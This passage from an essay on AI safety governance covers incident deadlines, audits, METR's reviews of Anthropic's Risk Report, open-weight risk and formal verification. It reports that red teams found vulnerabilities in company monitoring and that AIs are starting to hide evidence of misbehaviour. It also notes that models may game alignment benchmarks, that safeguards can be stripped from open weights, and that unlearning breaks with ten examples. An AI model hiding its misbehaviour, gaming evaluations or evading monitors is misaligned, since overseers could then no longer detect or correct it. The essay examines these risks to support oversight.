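New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but both start when a company learns of an incident. They speed up the last step of the loop, not detection, which took Anthropic seven months for its fourth incident. On its own, such a deadline even gives a company a small reason not to look for incidents. The EU Act handles this better because it makes monitoring a duty in itself. The penalties are another weakness. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law begins to apply.

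The American laws also leave companies to write the frameworks they must then follow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company had added a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

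Audits could expose a weak framework. Illinois is the first state to require them of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But checking whether a company kept its promises is much easier than checking whether those promises make its models safe. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of auditing lags behind the discussion of it. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to game it. The Illinois audits start in 2028, so researchers have about a year to develop better methods.

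### Deployers' own safety staff

The EU's duties for deployers reflect a wider argument that an organisation using AI needs its own safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate because they ran the models and had the transcripts. If a hospital connects a model it bought to its patient records, the developer doesn't know which patients the hospital treats or what its staff do with the model's advice, so it may not notice if the advice gets worse for one group of patients. Someone at the hospital has to watch for this and have the authority to switch the system off.

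Other industries divide responsibility in this way. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that made banks responsible for the risks of the quantitative models they use, including those they buy. The agencies also called for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people independent of a model's builders should question the model. In cloud computing, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there.

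Some small organisations can't hire specialists, and one part-time person may be enough for an internal tool with a few hundred users. Developers can also see patterns of attack across all their customers and study the inside of the model, advantages that no deployer can match. For the most dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons, developers have to provide the main controls, because no deployer, such as a hospital or bank, could repair the harm.

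Some evidence suggests that oversight by deployers finds failures. Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, surveyed 2,527 business decision-makers in 2026. Of the organisations with customer-facing AI agents, 74% had already shut one down or returned to an earlier version. Among those with the most developed oversight, 81% had done so. They may have noticed more of their failures, but they may also have been running more agents.

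### Processes that exist on paper

A company can document every step of the loop and still carry them out badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. The report's section on misalignment uses eight claims to argue that the risk is low, including that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds.

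Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from the internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

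So the company was probably right, but it might not have found out through this process if it had been wrong. Limited ability will also stop being a valid reason as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out a sign of trouble in the company's own report: one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed.

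Attacking a monitoring system is a more direct way to find out whether it works. METR's *Updates* page lists two such exercises in 2026, one on Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and one on OpenAI's in October. Each took three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. A description of a monitoring system is therefore poor evidence that the system would catch a capable model. The findings don't prove neglect, since any good red team would expect to find some vulnerabilities and both companies allowed the tests. In another post on the page, METR warns that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and recommends protecting the tools that record what AIs do as critical to security.

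METR also reviewed the risk report's section on AI speeding up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning on this subject.

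The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about those redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the missing material, saying it could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

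## Failures that cannot be repaired afterwards

Monitoring and response help only if some of the harm can still be prevented or repaired. In *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, Schneier describes two ways of making technology safe. Makers of aircraft, drugs and buildings try to get it right the first time, with years of testing and certification, because a mistake could kill thousands of people. Software companies release early and repair quickly, which people have accepted because most of the mistakes did little harm. Schneier worries that software now runs cars, pacemakers and power plants, where mistakes can do much more harm.

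To repair a flaw after release, someone has to report it, the maker has to write a patch, and the user has to install it. Schneier sees problems with each step. Copyright law deters researchers from looking for flaws. In a 2016 survey, about 20% of vulnerabilities had no patch on the day they became public, and makers fixed only another 1% within a month. The industry's rule of thumb is that a quarter of users install a patch on the day it comes out, a quarter within the month, a quarter within the year, and a quarter never. Cheap devices are harder to patch, because the engineers who wrote the software for a home router have often moved on to another job, and some devices can't accept a patch at all.

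Regulators could require certification for all this equipment, as they do for aircraft, but that would slow repairs. A certified product must be recertified after any change, and changing one line of an aeroplane's code can cost more than a million dollars and take a year. A comparable rule for AI would have prevented OpenAI from rewriting GPT-4o's instructions overnight in April 2025 to curb its flattery, though it might also have prevented the release of the flattering version.

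Schneier therefore wants to combine the two approaches. Engineers lack the skill to get complex software right the first time, so they have to patch quickly, but someone also has to limit the damage from the failures that this allows. He doesn't explain how to do that. Most of his complaints about patching don't apply to an AI model that its developer hosts, because every user gets the new version at once, but the damage done before the repair is still a problem.

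### Adding a loss that nobody can reverse

The earlier formula for expected harm left out losses that no response can undo. Adding them gives a second line, again purely as an illustration that comes from no source:

expected harm per month = failures per month × harm per day × (days to detect + days to repair)
+ failures per month × chance that a failure is irreversible × size of that loss

Suppose, as before, that a system fails twice a month, and that each failure does 10 units of harm a day until it is repaired, which takes 30 days. Suppose also that one failure in 10,000 is irreversible and does 10 million units of harm.

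| Change | Repairable harm | Irreversible harm | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Cut the delay to 3 days | 60 | 2,000 | 2,060 |
| Halve the failures | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Cut the delay to 3 days, which also makes irreversible losses ten times rarer | 60 | 200 | 260 |

Without the second line, the tenfold cut in delay was far better than halving the failures, but including that line makes prevention better unless a faster response also stops some failures before they become irreversible. A faster response can do this if the damage builds up gradually, as it does when an intruder needs days to reach what he wants, but not if all the damage comes in the first minute. The choice between prevention and response therefore depends heavily on how quickly a failure becomes irreversible.

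It also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. With these numbers, an irreversible loss would happen about once in 417 years. A company that went ten years without one would have seen 240 failures, and could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a failure causing an irreversible loss is below about 1.2%. That limit is more than 120 times the chance in the example. Card fraud, by contrast, happens often enough for its rate to be estimated.

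### Yampolskiy's single chance

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016; the second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker) argues that irreversible loss is what matters for the most powerful AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes Schneier twice, though not the maxim, and starts from much the same premise, that every security system will eventually fail. He calls this the Fundamental Theorem of Security.

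After most security failures, someone loses money, privacy or perhaps a life, and the defenders try again. Yampolskiy thinks failures of narrow AI, which works in a single domain, are about as serious. But if a superintelligence's safety mechanism fails, everyone may lose everything, with nobody left to learn from the mistake. The goal must therefore be to prevent every successful attack, which is impossible according to his theorem. He would prefer people to get the benefits of AI from narrow systems, but he sees no practical way to ban general ones.

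Schneier and Yampolskiy agree that defences fail but disagree about what to do afterwards, because Schneier assumes that defenders will get another chance. Yampolskiy's theorem is weaker than its name suggests. He tells anyone whose system has not failed to "just wait longer", so no record of success could count against the theorem.

He also describes success as all or nothing: "either you have a safe and controlled superintelligence or you don't". Yet he concedes that the best anyone can hope for is a "probabilistically safe system". Even if there are only two possible outcomes, work that reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 1% is worth doing.

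The argument also equates the failure of one safety mechanism with the failure of all of them. Schneier's intruder got past two defences but could still be caught at a third. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a system clever enough to defeat one safeguard on purpose would probably try to defeat the others too, so the failures wouldn't be independent, and all three could fail together much more often.

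The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence that being general is not enough to make an AI's failures final. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models work across many domains, and both companies got another chance after their models misbehaved. Much greater ability might make failures final, but nobody knows how much greater it would have to be. Yampolskiy himself says that identifying which projects might produce a general AI is an open problem. Developers may therefore be able to learn from failures up to some level of ability, which they won't recognise until they have passed it.

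### Casper's endless task

Casper doubts that there is one decisive point. In a March 2025 essay that cites Narayanan and Kapoor but not Schneier, he argues that transformative technologies cause a long series of problems. If AI becomes very powerful and humanity survives, he argues, either one coalition will control it worldwide or it will spread. He expects it to spread because earlier transformative technologies did. Nuclear weapons could have given one country a form of global control in the 1940s, but no country achieved it.

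Once powerful AI has spread, technical alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe could come from the combined effects of many systems and everyone in control of an AI were benevolent and responsible. Casper compares this to nuclear technology. Engineers have practically solved its alignment problem, since reactors make power and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. He therefore wants the AI safety community to focus on building governments' expertise, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

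His comparison also supports Yampolskiy's argument. The damage from a nuclear war may be impossible to repair, so the institutions that prevent one have to succeed every year. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without a nuclear war would be about 37%. Because the task has no end, the annual risk has to keep falling.

One commenter objected that technical alignment is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Without it, the commenter argued, more and more people would learn a profitable way to make powerful AIs that don't care whether humans live or die. The commenter compared this to research on dangerous viruses, where inventing better precautions is worthwhile even though some scientists work under inadequate ones.

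Casper replied that he was glad such precautions existed, but he thought leading companies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. He added that progress on alignment also speeds up AI development and makes misuse more harmful. He also thought that people were, more likely than not, already good enough at alignment. Later evidence, such as Anthropic's failure to find a single root cause for its models' recklessness, counts against this last view.

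Another commenter argued that there would be a decisive period, lasting a few decades at most. Systems much more competent than people would solve most of today's coordination problems, and humanity would hand over control to some kind of successor. Casper answered that this view depends on ordinary institutions losing control to a small regime, which he thinks unlikely, and that people could use the view to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied assuming such a regime and said that greater intelligence would change institutions, much as the internet and democracy already had.

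This disagreement is about how capable AI will become and how soon, and arguments about institutions cannot settle it. But for now both views imply much of the same work, because a decisive period of twenty years would need monitoring, audits and repair throughout. The views differ on how much effort to put into getting the handover right.

### Models that nobody can recall

Developers already routinely publish models' weights for anyone to download, and they can't undo this. OpenAI could replace its flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this rollback with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company can't take back.

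Hosting sites can remove their copies of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it. In this respect, an open-weight model is more like Schneier's home router than ChatGPT. If a user never updates, the formula's number of days to repair has no limit.

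An irreversible release doesn't have to cause irreversible harm. If a model only helps people write spam, email companies can filter the spam. The danger is greater with abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The leading open-weight models are now less than a year behind the best closed ones, by the report's estimate.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes which responses are still possible after a developer releases an open-weight model. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in showing that developers can release them responsibly. The developer can monitor a released model only indirectly, by studying how people abuse similar models that companies host, testing modified copies that people share in public, and exchanging warnings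 with other organisations. If the model turns out to be too dangerous, society at large has to respond, for example through better cyberdefences or through DNA suppliers who check what customers order.

Most of the work therefore has to come before the release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers:

- Test the worst case, by training the model to misbehave and measuring what it can then do. One skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves.
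- Set a lower limit for dangerous abilities than they would for a model they host.
- Filter hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. A user can still supply the missing information later, for instance through a search tool.
- Release in stages. With GLM-5.3, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the weights came last.

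Safeguards added after training are much weaker than filtering the training data. Researchers have shown that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples can break the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that filtering seemed more robust, but that protections for open-weight models remained immature overall. Developers of these models have to get safety right before release, just as aircraft makers do before a first flight, but developers have far less reliable ways of testing it.

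Openness helps with some kinds of response, because outside researchers can examine the model for flaws and defenders can adapt it and run it on their own machines. Still, Tse and colleagues are too quick to leave loss of control out of their framework because no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. OpenAI could pause access to its long-running model, but nobody could pause every copy of an open-weight model.

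### Software without flaws

The case for detection and response began with the premise that flaws are inevitable. In 2026, AI gave people a reason to question that premise, at least for software. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and fixed them. According to TechSpot, an earlier Anthropic model had flagged only 22 in Firefox 148, and Mozilla's Bobby Holley wrote that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively. Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), provided that defenders could write patches and get them to users quickly.

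The jump from 22 to 271 partly supports the old premise, because Firefox still contained hundreds of flaws after experts had been attacking it for two decades. But Mozilla has removed those flaws for good, and the number remaining will fall if people and AIs can repair flaws faster than they write new ones.

In essays on his blog, Schneier on Security, Schneier called code without vulnerabilities "an impossible goal", but allowed that very good tools could make code "essentially vulnerability-free". He expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, after a more dangerous period in which finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it. Many household appliances and industrial machines will never get patches. For these, he and his co-author Barath Raghavan recommend a restrictive firewall, a product that depends on a process of constant updating.

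Even the best search may miss flaws. Formal verification avoids this by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input within a defined range. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

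Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of their built-in checks. The proof checker Rocq verified the results, and the work took a few weeks.

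A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proofs total about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library. Schneier had cited the persistence of buffer overflows as evidence that flaws are inevitable, but Claude proved that these programs had no buffer overflows left.

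The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of a program that runs one thread at a time on a RISC-V processor under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover other ways of using the libraries, and Claude could not prove every target. Where Claude had to repair the code first, the proof applies only to the repaired version, which users must then install. A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. For example, Schneier's file-encryption product, which saved its key in readable form, could have passed a proof of this kind.

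*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that describe what the code should do and how the processor behaves, which people have to trust. If those lines are wrong, a valid proof may establish the wrong thing.

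Companies that sell verification disagree about how much this changes. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next flaw. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are more cautious because they think the hard part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, gives an example that supports them. Fuzzing a verified compression program exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed was correct.

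None of these proofs is about how an AI model behaves. Engineers could prove that the software running a model never crashes, and the model could still give a terrorist useful advice. The model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and to prove that it is safe, someone would first have to define safety precisely. A rule against using memory outside a fixed area is precise enough for a proof, but a rule against helping criminals isn't, because a phishing email can be identical to an honest one. Continual learning would also change the weights, and a proof about the old weights might not hold for the new ones.

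Proofs are more useful for the software around a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts formal verification as evidence that containment works, provided the verified system matches the one engineers build. Engineers might prove, for example, that an agent can't alter its own log or reach the internet from a test environment. A proof would have prevented Anthropic's incidents only if it had also covered how people configured the tests.
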